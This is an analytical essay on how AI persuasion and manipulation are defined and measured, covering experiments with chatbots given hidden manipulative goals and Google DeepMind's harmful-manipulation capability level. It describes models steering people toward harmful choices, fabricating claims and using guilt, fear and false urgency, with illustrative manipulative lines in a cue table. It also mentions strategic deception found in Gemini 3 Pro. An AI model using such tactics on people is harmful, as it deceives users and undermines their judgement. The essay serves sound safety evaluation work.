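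Someone would have to make these decisions, and all the candidates have drawbacks. A developer has a commercial interest in the result. A government could be tempted to classify criticism of its policies as false. Expert consensus is better, but somebody still has to say what it is. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told ChatGPT to persuade people of the consensus view among academic economists and left it to determine what that view was. This is convenient for an experiment but would be a strange way to run a safety test, because one model would be judged against another model's account of the consensus.

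The most defensible approach is for the developer to use only settled questions, dropping any that informed people seriously dispute, and to publish the answers with evidence before testing begins. The test would then measure how well a model can mislead people about matters such as the moon landing, and the developer would have to assume that the ability carries over to live controversies. That assumption seems reasonable, since Costello and colleagues found that promoting conspiracy beliefs worked across many topics.

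Even with a perfect answer key, an accuracy-sensitive test would miss a large part of politics. Whether a tariff raises prices is a factual question, but people's support for it also depends partly on their values. A chatbot that persuaded a million voters to support the tariff without changing any of their factual beliefs would score zero on such a test. Yet influence on elections is one of the main reasons for wanting a belief-change threshold. Accuracy-sensitive tests could therefore supplement a general measure of persuasion, but they couldn't replace it.

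### Four cases

The table below compares the three main definitions, using a cut-off of 10 points for belief change. The figures in the first three rows are for GPT-4o, which was used in all three roles in the 2026 experiments. The verdicts apply to what the model does in each conversation. A mechanism-based definition that also covers what a model *can* do must give the first three rows the same verdict, because the honest debunker and the fabricating promoter are the same model with different instructions.

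| Case | Belief-change definition | Mechanism-based definition | Two-part definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debunker, who lowers belief by 11.0 points | Dangerous, because the direction doesn't matter | Not dangerous, because it uses relevant facts that people can weigh | Not dangerous, because there is neither a manipulative tactic nor a harm |
| Fabricating promoter, who raises belief by 11.9 points | Dangerous | Dangerous, because it deceives people | Dangerous if the false belief is likely to cause enough harm, as one about a vaccine might |
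| Promoter using selected true facts, who raises belief by 4.6 points | Not dangerous at this cut-off, but dangerous at a cut-off of 4 | Dangerous if leaving out important context counts as manipulation | Dangerous only if the omissions count as manipulation and enough harm is likely |
| Manipulator who fails to change anyone's belief | Not dangerous | Dangerous on most versions, though some theories hold that manipulation has to succeed | Dangerous only if the same tactic is likely to work on other people and harm them |

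## Whether manipulative tactics predict changed beliefs

In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues found a weak and inconsistent link between manipulative tactics and outcomes. They note that a strong link would give developers a practical early warning. Developers could then forecast a model's effect on people by counting the tactics in its messages. The mechanism-based and belief-change definitions would also mostly flag the same models, because a manipulator would rarely fail to change anyone's mind.

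### The DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, which had already gone through a smaller test for its release. About a third of the participants read the control cards. The rest had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal. The researchers instructed the "goal plus cues" version to use manipulative cues and the "goal only" version not to deceive the participant or make up misinformation.

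Participants in the policy studies considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In the finance studies they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small real bonus on their choice. In the health studies they chose between two supplements and could spend some of their bonus on a trial pack.

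The researchers counted flips among people who initially disagreed with the model's position. For people who started neutral or in agreement, they counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

Akbulut and colleagues chose the eight cues from the longer list in El-Sayed and colleagues' framework after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The examples below are made-up statements from a model arguing for facial recognition.

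| Cue | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False promises | Offering a benefit that is very unlikely to arrive | "Put these cameras up and your street will never have another burglary." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision by stressing a short deadline or a shortage | "You need to make up your mind today." |
| Appeals to guilt | Making people feel they have done wrong, or would do wrong by not acting | "Could you face the parents of the next missing child?" |
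| Appeals to fear | Exaggerating a real danger or inventing one | "Without this, nobody who uses your station is safe." |
| Othering and maligning | Giving an out-group bad qualities or blaming it unfairly | "The people fighting this care more about criminals than about you." |
| Doubt in the environment | Undermining trust in the people and institutions around the user | "You won't get the truth about this from the news." |
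| Doubt in the user's perception | Undermining people's trust in their own judgement or memory | "I don't think you're remembering that correctly." |
| Social conformity pressure | Pushing people to fit in with a group | "Everyone else in your town has come round to it." |

Most of the listed tactics are forms of pressure or ways of creating distrust. An invented crime statistic would count only if it supported a listed tactic, such as a false promise or an exaggerated danger. The count therefore misses much ordinary deception.

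### How well the judge recognised the cues

The language model that judged the policy conversations was right 94.8% of the time on a set of clear examples that outside experts had labelled. It matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set, which the researchers built from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The harder set contained many borderline cases and no obvious negatives.

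People did no better at agreeing with each other. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, experts and the judge scored 0.15 on a small sample of the hard cases, while experts and laypeople scored slightly below zero. It is evidently hard for anyone to tell whether a sentence about missing children is a guilt trip or a relevant consideration.

If the judge often mislabels individual messages, any link between a particular cue and a person's change of mind will look weaker than it is. The comparison between the two versions of the model is less affected by these errors, because the researchers assigned people to the versions at random and the comparison requires only that one version really used more cues. The judge flagged cues in 30.3% of one version's responses and 8.8% of the other's, a gap that labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain.

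The rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3% when a second language model played the participant. A developer that measured propensity only with simulated users would have reported more than twice as many cues as real people encountered.

### More cues, similar outcomes

The table gives the percentage of eligible people who showed each outcome, calculated from the study's published counts. The last column shows whether the difference between the two versions of the model was statistically significant.

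| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Goal plus cues | Did the versions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | No |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | No |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | No |
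| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | No |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | No |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | No |

The cues were counted only for policy. On that subject, the goal-plus-cues version used them more than three times as often but did not do significantly better on any of the four outcomes. Across all three subjects, the versions differed significantly in three of twelve comparisons, none of which were about what people did.

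Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues does not necessarily make manipulation more successful. This is fair, but the table does not show that the cues had no effect. The goal-plus-cues version did better in all twelve comparisons, though some of the differences were very small. The comparisons aren't independent, because the same people supplied both beliefs and behaviour, but the consistent direction is still suggestive. The studies were also too small to rule out a modest advantage. By a rough calculation, the policy figures for flips are compatible with effects ranging from a 2-point disadvantage to a 10-point advantage for the extra cues.

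The unequal control cards don't affect this comparison, since neither version of the model involved cards. In health, though, the goal-only version strengthened beliefs in fewer people than the cards did.

### The exceptions in finance and health

The three significant differences do not establish that manipulative tactics work, even for money and medicine. Nobody knows whether the goal-plus-cues version used more cues in those conversations, because the researchers had checked their judge only on policy and did not use it elsewhere. The two sets of instructions also differed in more than the cues, since only the goal-only set told the model to avoid deception and misinformation.

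That restriction may have mattered most in the health studies, because the supplements were fictional and a model that followed it could add little to their short descriptions. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. In the health studies, they rated the goal-only version 2.8 on a five-point scale for knowledge of the subject and 2.7 for helpfulness, compared with 3.3 and 3.2 for the other version. In the policy studies, where both versions could draw on real facts, the ratings were almost identical.

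If this is right, the health result reflects a freedom to embellish more than guilt trips or false deadlines. Embellishing is also a manipulative tactic, so the result would show that a tactic missing from the list of cues had a larger effect than the ones on it, not that tactics are irrelevant. Checking the health transcripts for invented claims would help settle the question.

### What the individual cues predicted

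Akbulut and colleagues also looked at whether people changed their minds more often in policy conversations that contained a particular cue. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on the user's environment were associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with signing the petition or donating.

In her post about the study, King suggests that certain tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes, but says this needs further research. Her caution is necessary because the researchers did not randomly assign individual cues to conversations. For example, a model might use guilt only after its other arguments have failed. Guilt would then appear mostly in conversations with stubborn people, and would be associated with less belief change even if it made those people slightly more likely to change their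 minds.

The policy under discussion could also produce a misleading correlation between a manipulative cue and belief change. One of the American questions was whether the government should stop funding the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. A model arguing for the cut would naturally say that these broadcasters are biased, which comes close to the definition of sowing doubt about the environment. If people happened to have weak views about broadcasting, the cue would correlate with belief change even if it had caused none.

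Both explanations are guesses, but the correlations don't rule them out. The correlations would therefore be very weak evidence for a developer's decision to ban talk of media bias and permit guilt trips.

### A hidden goal without a list of tactics

Manipulative chatbots had large effects in an earlier and much smaller experiment, which seems at first to point the other way. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine themselves in three situations each. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others decided how to respond to emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation offered one good option and three harmful ones. For the fitness tracker, one harmful option was a product that showed the signs of an online scam.

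Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The neutral chatbot tried to help. The manipulative chatbot secretly tried to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and was told it would get 100 points for succeeding. A third chatbot had the same aim and scoring, plus a list of eleven psychological strategies, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

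| Chatbot | Harmful shifts, products | Harmful shifts, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal plus strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

A harmful shift occurs when someone moves from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. The hidden goal at least doubled the rate of harmful shifts in both settings, and adding the list of strategies did not raise it further.

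This agrees with the DeepMind results more than it first appears to, because in both experiments giving a model a goal had a large effect, and telling it which tactics to use had little or none. Sabour and colleagues found large effects because they compared chatbots given the goal of misleading people with one given the goal of helping them. The DeepMind study had no helpful chatbot, and both versions of its model argued for something.

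The experiment also doesn't show that tactics are useless. The chatbot without the list was told to consider each user's personality and vulnerabilities before replying, and it may well have used flattery and false urgency on its own. Sabour and colleagues report the frequency of the strategies only for the chatbot that had the list. The result therefore suggests a different worry, that a capable model can manipulate people without being given a list of tactics.

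The chatbot with the list also made little use of heavy pressure. In product discussions, it most often associated the option with happiness, in about 30% of its responses. Guilt trips and urgency each appeared in 3% or fewer. Even so, 29% of the people who discussed products with it spontaneously mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the other manipulative chatbot and nobody for the neutral one. The difference between the two manipulative chatbots was not statistically significant, since each group had only 38 people. But it suggests that extra tactics might add so little partly because they make some people suspicious.

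### Facts, true and false

Political experiments give a better idea of what changes people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They randomly assigned the model one of eight persuasion strategies in each conversation, so they could compare the strategies' effects directly.

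Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

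None of these strategies is manipulative in itself, so the experiment doesn't directly test appeals to guilt or fear. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, as in the later experiments with debaters and canvassers. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise.

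Many of the extra claims were wrong. When that model was instructed to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies at each turn also made small and large open models more persuasive, by 2.3 points, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

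The evidence is against the idea that these models persuaded people by lying to them. For a given number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and this did not make it significantly more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But together the results suggest that false claims are mostly a by-product of trying to produce as many facts as possible, because a model that does this runs out of good ones and starts making mistakes.

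Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, found something similar in real election campaigns. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed voters' preferences more than video advertisements usually do. According to Nature Asia (2025), facts and evidence about policy persuaded people more than arguments about the candidates' personalities. In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

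Nature Asia also reports that the researchers had told the models to be truthful and that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The models still made false claims, moved voters and misinformed some of them. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* adds that the chatbots were equally persuasive whether they told the truth or lied.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the conspiracy experiments, in which telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The most likely explanation is that some conclusions have more true arguments available than others. A model arguing for a tax cut can find plenty of accurate points, so it loses little by giving up false ones, but a model arguing that the moon landing was a hoax has far fewer accurate points to use. False claims may therefore add a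 lot to persuasion when the conclusion is false, and very little when it is one on which reasonable people disagree.

### Testing the tactic detectors

Akbulut and colleagues may have found a weak link between tactics and effects only because they chose the wrong eight cues. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of measures on conversations about everyday problems. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for advice on topics such as loneliness, investing or online privacy. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim that was either beneficial or harmful, such as making the user dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

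The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using methods from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation and deceit. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how much people's beliefs changed. These included ratings of truthfulness and fairness, and a yes-or-no judgment of whether the model had used any unethical strategy. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

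Shen and colleagues point out that these detectors may still recognise manipulative language, as intended. But the study makes it less likely that a somewhat better list of cues would make tactic counts useful for predicting belief change.

They also asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final answer directly. These predictions did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between the predicted and actual shifts. Knowing each person's starting answer may have helped, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up. The errors were also large, averaging about 14 points for GPT-4o. People's answers moved nearly 16 points on average, up or down, so always predicting no change would have been almost as accurate.

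### Using one measure in place of the other

Suppose a developer judges a model's persuasive power by counting manipulative cues, and trains it until the share of responses with such cues in policy conversations falls from 30.3% to 8.8%. If the model behaved like the goal-only version in the DeepMind study, it would keep most of its influence while looking much safer. That version flipped 14 percentage points more people than the cards did, compared with 18 points for the version with more cues. The developer would have removed about 70% of the manipulative responses but only about a fifth of the extra flips.

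Cue counts can also overstate influence. A chatbot that tries to make every user feel guilty will have a high count even if most users find it irritating and ignore it. The count is still relevant to process harm, and it is misleading only when a developer presents it as a measure of how many people's beliefs the model could change.

Changed beliefs are not a reliable sign of manipulative tactics either. In the finance studies, 62% of the people who initially opposed the goal-only version's choice of fund came to favour it, compared with 35% of those who read cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the model may have helped people engage with the technical details. If so, some of the shift was learning, although the model was also promoting one fund over the other. A developer would have to read the conversations to find out how much of the shift was learning.

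In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to commit to an action, such as signing a petition or paying for a trial, but fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. A developer that tested only belief, or only Americans, could have considerably misjudged the model's influence in India.

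The number of checkable claims predicts persuasion better than any manipulative cue, but limiting it would make little sense, because a doctor's careful explanation or a good newspaper article also contains many checkable claims. It would be more sensible to reduce the share of claims that are false, which a developer has reason to do regardless of the effect on persuasion. However, the model would probably remain about as persuasive as before on contested political questions.

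These findings weaken one argument for mechanism-based definitions, which is that stopping a bad tactic will prevent many kinds of damage at once. They don't affect the argument that deceiving or frightening people is wrong even when it fails. They also don't rule out that some tactics work, because nobody has yet tested the cues one at a time. A researcher could do this by giving two groups the same arguments in the same order and adding an appeal to guilt for only one of them. Any difference between the groups would then be due to that appeal.

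## Which definition Google DeepMind's harmful-manipulation level adopts

Google DeepMind's harmful-manipulation level uses a belief-change definition with a harm condition. A model reaches the level when it can change people's beliefs and behaviour so much in high-stakes situations that severe harm can reasonably be expected. The main test for the level measures how far people's views and actions move. A model could therefore get a top score without using manipulative tactics, although the word "manipulative" in the level's wording suggests that the definition also requires them.

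### The wording of the level

Google introduced the harmful-manipulation level in September 2025, in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The definition is one long sentence, and most of its phrases leave something important unspecified.

| Phrase | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Possesses manipulative capabilities" | An ability, whether or not the model normally uses it | What makes an ability manipulative |
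| "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" | A large effect that recurs across conversations | How large, and whether a change in belief alone is enough |
| "in identified high stakes contexts" | Situations that Google has picked out | Which situations |
| "over the course of interactions with the model" | Influence through contact with the model itself | How long the contact lasts |
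| "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | Foreseeable harm, very large and beyond what would happen without generative AI | How much harm is severe |

The choice between definitions depends on what "manipulative" means. If it is a separate condition, an honest model can never reach the level, however persuasive it is. If it only means able to change beliefs and behaviour a great deal, honesty makes no difference. The framework doesn't settle the question. Google added a glossary in version 3.1, but the entry for harmful manipulation refers only to models with "high manipulative capabilities" that someone might misuse.

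Google's levels for weapons of mass destruction and cyber attacks end with the same phrase about additional expected harm, so the harm condition is a standard part of its misuse levels. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of a disaster can count as much as a near-certain smaller loss. A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. Strictly, the baseline applies to the harm and not to the change in belief, so Google would have to compare the damage that fraudsters or propagandists could do with the model against the damage they already do with phone calls, leaflets and paid staff.

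The phrase about interactions considerably narrows the level, which King describes as covering "direct human-AI interactions". OpenAI's abandoned persuasion category covered articles, but a model that wrote thousands of fake news articles for a propagandist to post would probably fall outside Google DeepMind's level, since the readers would never interact with the model.

Google also labels the level "exploratory", calls research on the subject "nascent" and warns that it may change the level substantially. Version 3.0 still set explicit criteria for accepting the risk at every misuse level, including manipulation. It set none for the misalignment levels, which were also exploratory and covered the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. On paper, a model that reached the manipulation level would need safeguards and a safety case, just as one that reached the cyber level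 would.

### What version 3.1 changed

Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, kept the definition of the manipulation level word for word. Misalignment lost its exploratory label when Google merged it with another category, so manipulation is now the only level still labelled exploratory. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, reports that this was the first version released without a press release, although Google added a short note to its 2025 announcement.

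Google raised the recommended security for the weights of a model at this level from 2 to 2+ on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. The plus sign stands for extra measures, such as background checks on staff and round-the-clock incident response, to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. Google made the same change for weapons and cyber attacks, so it reflects a general concern about theft more than a new view of manipulation. Google still justifies its recommendation for the manipulation level by arguing that the harm would unfold fairly slowly and that society could defend itself, which count against very costly security. That is a reason for not going higher than 2+, but it doesn't explain the rise from 2.

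The update also introduced *tracked capability levels*, which mark when a model could cause significant but not severe harm. Google set them for weapons and misalignment but not for manipulation, though it may add others. A chatbot that cheated many people out of modest sums could therefore do significant harm without reaching any of the framework's capability levels.

A less noticeable change concerns the alert threshold. Under version 3.0, if a model reached the threshold but remained far from the CCL, Google might respond by assessing it further. Under version 3.1, the response may include moving the threshold. This is sensible if the first threshold was too cautious. But Google hasn't published a figure for the manipulation threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell if it moved.

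In late July 2026, version 3.1 was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list.

### The Gemini 3 Pro test

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the level two months after introducing it. The report adopts El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between process harm and outcome harm, then sets process harm aside. Google explains that it "focuses on outcome harms" because the framework is about capabilities. This choice rules out a purely mechanism-based definition.

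For the main experiment, Google recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In the adversarial condition, 421 people talked to a chatbot that had instructions to win them over to a particular position and a set of manipulative tactics it could use or ignore. The other 189, the control group, read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after. To measure behaviour, Google recorded whether participants were willing to sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause. It then compared the two groups using odds ratios.

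This calculation does not depend on how the chatbot changed someone's mind. The test also had no group whose chatbot was given the same goal but no list of tactics, so it could not show whether the tactics added anything. Akbulut and colleagues included such a group in their later study of 10,101 people and found that the list of tactics made little difference on policy questions.

Google measured propensity separately, by counting manipulative cues in simulated conversations and in transcripts from the experiment. Gemini 3 Pro used these cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when instructed only to help a simulated user reach a decision.

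The efficacy results did not show the same increase. Both models had a significantly larger effect than the flashcards on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. With a sample of this size, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement. Google concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold, though it didn't say what the threshold was.

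Here the two definitions would lead a developer to different conclusions. Under a mechanism-based definition, a model that manipulates more often, even when someone has only asked for help, has moved closer to the danger level. Google DeepMind treated the increase as something to monitor and perhaps reduce, but based its verdict mainly on efficacy, explaining that the level "focuses specifically on misuse and manipulation".

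Google also had outside testers send the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy. They found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. This is useful evidence about what the model writes, but it doesn't show how many people the responses would have convinced.

### Later models

In February 2026, Google reported results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it tested in Deep Think, a mode that lets the model reason for longer. The largest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6 compared with a baseline without AI, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The model did not reach the alert threshold. The summary of the result doesn't mention manipulative cues.

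If Google states its alert threshold as an odds ratio for belief change, the threshold must be higher than 3.6. The model card doesn't give the percentages behind that ratio, so readers can't tell how many people changed their minds or how much further a model would have to go to reach the threshold. If 25 of every 100 people changed their minds after reading the cards, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 55 did so after talking to the model. If only 5 did so after reading the cards, it would mean that about 16 did so after talking to the model.

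Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers manipulation at much greater length. Its assessment of the manipulation level takes up about 11 pages, compared with about five for the weapons level and two for the cyber level. The report still has no tracked level for manipulation. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological harm, but none for manipulation.

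### Evidence that Google means manipulation

There is a respectable case for the opposite reading, that the level does require manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the level in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that it "builds on and operationalizes" research into the mechanisms that drive manipulation. In March 2026, King defined harmful manipulation as exploiting people's emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices, and contrasted it with the use of facts and evidence. She also tied the experiments on efficacy and propensity to the level. If her definition governs the level, reaching it requires both a bad tactic and a harmful result, so an honest persuader would not reach it.

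The test's design offers some support. Google told the model to push people towards a position and supplied the tactics for doing so, rather than measuring the effect of an ordinary conversation. It is therefore natural to describe whatever followed as the effect of attempted manipulation.

But an instruction to persuade doesn't make every resulting argument manipulative. In the larger study, most of the model's responses on policy contained none of the listed cues, even when the researchers told it to use them. A measure of all the persuasion cannot isolate the manipulative part. Google nevertheless calls the result "manipulative" efficacy in its safety reports, a label Akbulut and colleagues avoided.

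The announcements are good evidence of what worries Google's staff, but the tests are better evidence of what would make them act. If a future Gemini model persuaded far more people than the cards do, and its transcripts contained only accurate and relevant facts, the published method would not have an assessor subtract this honest persuasion before comparing the score with the alert threshold. Axios's label for the new category, "persuasiveness", leaves out the harm but describes fairly accurately what the efficacy test measures.

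Tactics could still matter after a model reaches an alert threshold, because the experts who then review it for Google could decide that a scrupulously honest model lacks "manipulative capabilities". Neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that threshold. Google could settle the question by stating in the framework whether a model that persuades only by honest means can reach the harmful-manipulation level.

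### Why a misuse threshold can ignore a model's inclinations

Google prefers efficacy to propensity because it treats manipulation as a form of misuse. A misuse level concerns what a malicious person could do with the model. Such a person will tell the model to manipulate people, try several prompts and keep the one that works. If they steal the weights, they can also remove the model's training against manipulation. The size of the model's effect under hostile instructions is therefore a much better guide to what it could do for a determined fraudster than how often it manipulates people unasked.

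This is a strong argument for testing the model under hostile instructions, but it doesn't show that tactics are irrelevant. Some crimes depend on deceit, such as convincing a pensioner that the government is about to freeze her account when it isn't. A model that was extremely persuasive when the facts supported its case, but bad at deceiving people, would be of little use for that fraud. It could still be very useful in an election, where a campaign can win votes with true but one-sided claims. To assess fraud in particular, a developer would need to measure how well the model persuades people of false claims.

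The argument also leaves out harm that involves no malicious user. A model trained on people's approval might learn to flatter them or play on their guilt, and then do so in millions of ordinary conversations. The rise in cues when Gemini 3 Pro was only supposed to help someone decide is a small sign of this problem. Google does assess some dangerous inclinations under misalignment. For example, Google DeepMind reports that outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in Gemini 3 Pro in certain limited cases. Google's staff judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at hiding its actions or understanding its own situation. But those assessments concern whether a model could undermine human control. A chatbot that made its users anxious and dependent, without trying to escape anyone's control, fits neither category well.

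A model's willingness to obey malicious requests also counts for little in Google's level, because the level describes what a model could do without safeguards. A model can therefore reach it even if it refuses every such request, and complying with them all isn't enough without sufficient persuasive ability. Willingness matters a great deal, though, when someone has only the public version of a model. Kowal and colleagues, who found Gemini 3 Pro much more willing than Gemini 2.5 Pro to argue for extremely harmful acts, warn that terrorist groups could use such models to radicalise vulnerable people.

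Until a model reaches the level, the framework doesn't require Google to show that the model's refusals and other safeguards against manipulation work. King notes that Google separately tests its safeguards on subjects such as terrorism. Those results don't determine whether a model has reached the manipulation level.

### How an honest debunker would score

An honest debunker would probably score high on the efficacy test. In the first debunking experiment of 2024, 27% of believers who had a conversation about their theory ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2% of those who did not. The odds ratio is about 18, five times the highest one Google reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

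The comparison exaggerates the debunker's strength, because the debunker's control group received no arguments about the theory. If cards arguing against the theory had brought 10% of believers below the midpoint, the odds ratio would have been about 3.3. That would still be close to the score of a Gemini model given instructions to persuade and a list of manipulative tactics.

Now suppose the debunker is correcting false beliefs about a vaccine during an epidemic. The context is plainly high-stakes, and people who change their minds may also change what they do. Only the phrase "manipulative capabilities" and the clause about severe harm could keep the debunker below the level. The efficacy test doesn't check whether capabilities are manipulative, so excluding the debunker depends mostly on the severe-harm clause.

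Whether the harm clause succeeds depends on what Google is judging. If it is judging the debunking itself, the clause excludes it, since people who give up a false belief about a vaccine are less likely to come to harm. But a CCL concerns what someone could do with the model's abilities, so Costello and colleagues' dual-use point applies here too. An excellent debunker might well reach the level because of the falsehoods it could spread under other instructions. That verdict is much less absurd than calling the debunking dangerous, so in principle the harm clause answers the simplest version of the objection.

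### From a test score to severe harm

The rescue works only if someone estimates the harm, and an odds ratio is far from enough to estimate it. A gang might send a million pensioners a message about a fake investment that costs each victim €40,000. Without AI, it would cheat 1% of the people who reply, and a chatbot with an odds ratio of 3.6 would raise that to about 3.5%.

| People who reply | Victims without AI | Victims with the chatbot | Additional loss |
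|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | about 350 | about €10 million |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | about 7,000 | about €200 million |

The chatbot is equally persuasive in both rows, but the additional harm is 20 times as large in the second. Google's experiment could not have distinguished between them, because all its participants had already agreed to take part. Google's framework gives no figure for severe harm, so it is unclear whether even the second row would qualify. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets the figure at hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the harm in either row.

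In areas other than manipulation, Google has done more to connect its tests with damage. Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the previous 15 years. Experts estimated what each stage of an attack had cost the attackers and how much of that work AI might take over. For manipulation, the report says only that Google concentrated on high-risk domains where its own experts thought severe harm was most plausible. It doesn't name the domains, describe an attack or estimate how many people would have to change their minds.

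Part of the reason is surely that such estimates are hard to make. An investigator can often reconstruct how hackers broke into a network, but nobody can say with much confidence which conversation changed a voter's mind. Google concedes that even its estimates for weapons are highly uncertain. Still, a rough scenario would help, because outsiders could see what the company was assuming about reach and losses.

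The choice of domain also matters. Petitions and donations are natural measures of political behaviour, but they reveal little about whether someone would move their pension or stop taking their medicine. King reports that success in one domain does not predict success in another. A reassuring result in one domain is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a model could be dangerous in just one of the "identified" contexts.

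Even a model that reached the level might face few new restrictions. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. The baseline without generative AI prevents Google from using this argument to deny that a model has reached the level, but Google can still use it when deciding whether to release the model. The argument is stronger for persuasion than for most dangerous abilities, because several companies already sell models that persuade people better than campaign advertisements do. If every developer reasoned this way, all of them could release highly manipulative models, and each could correctly say that its own had made little difference.
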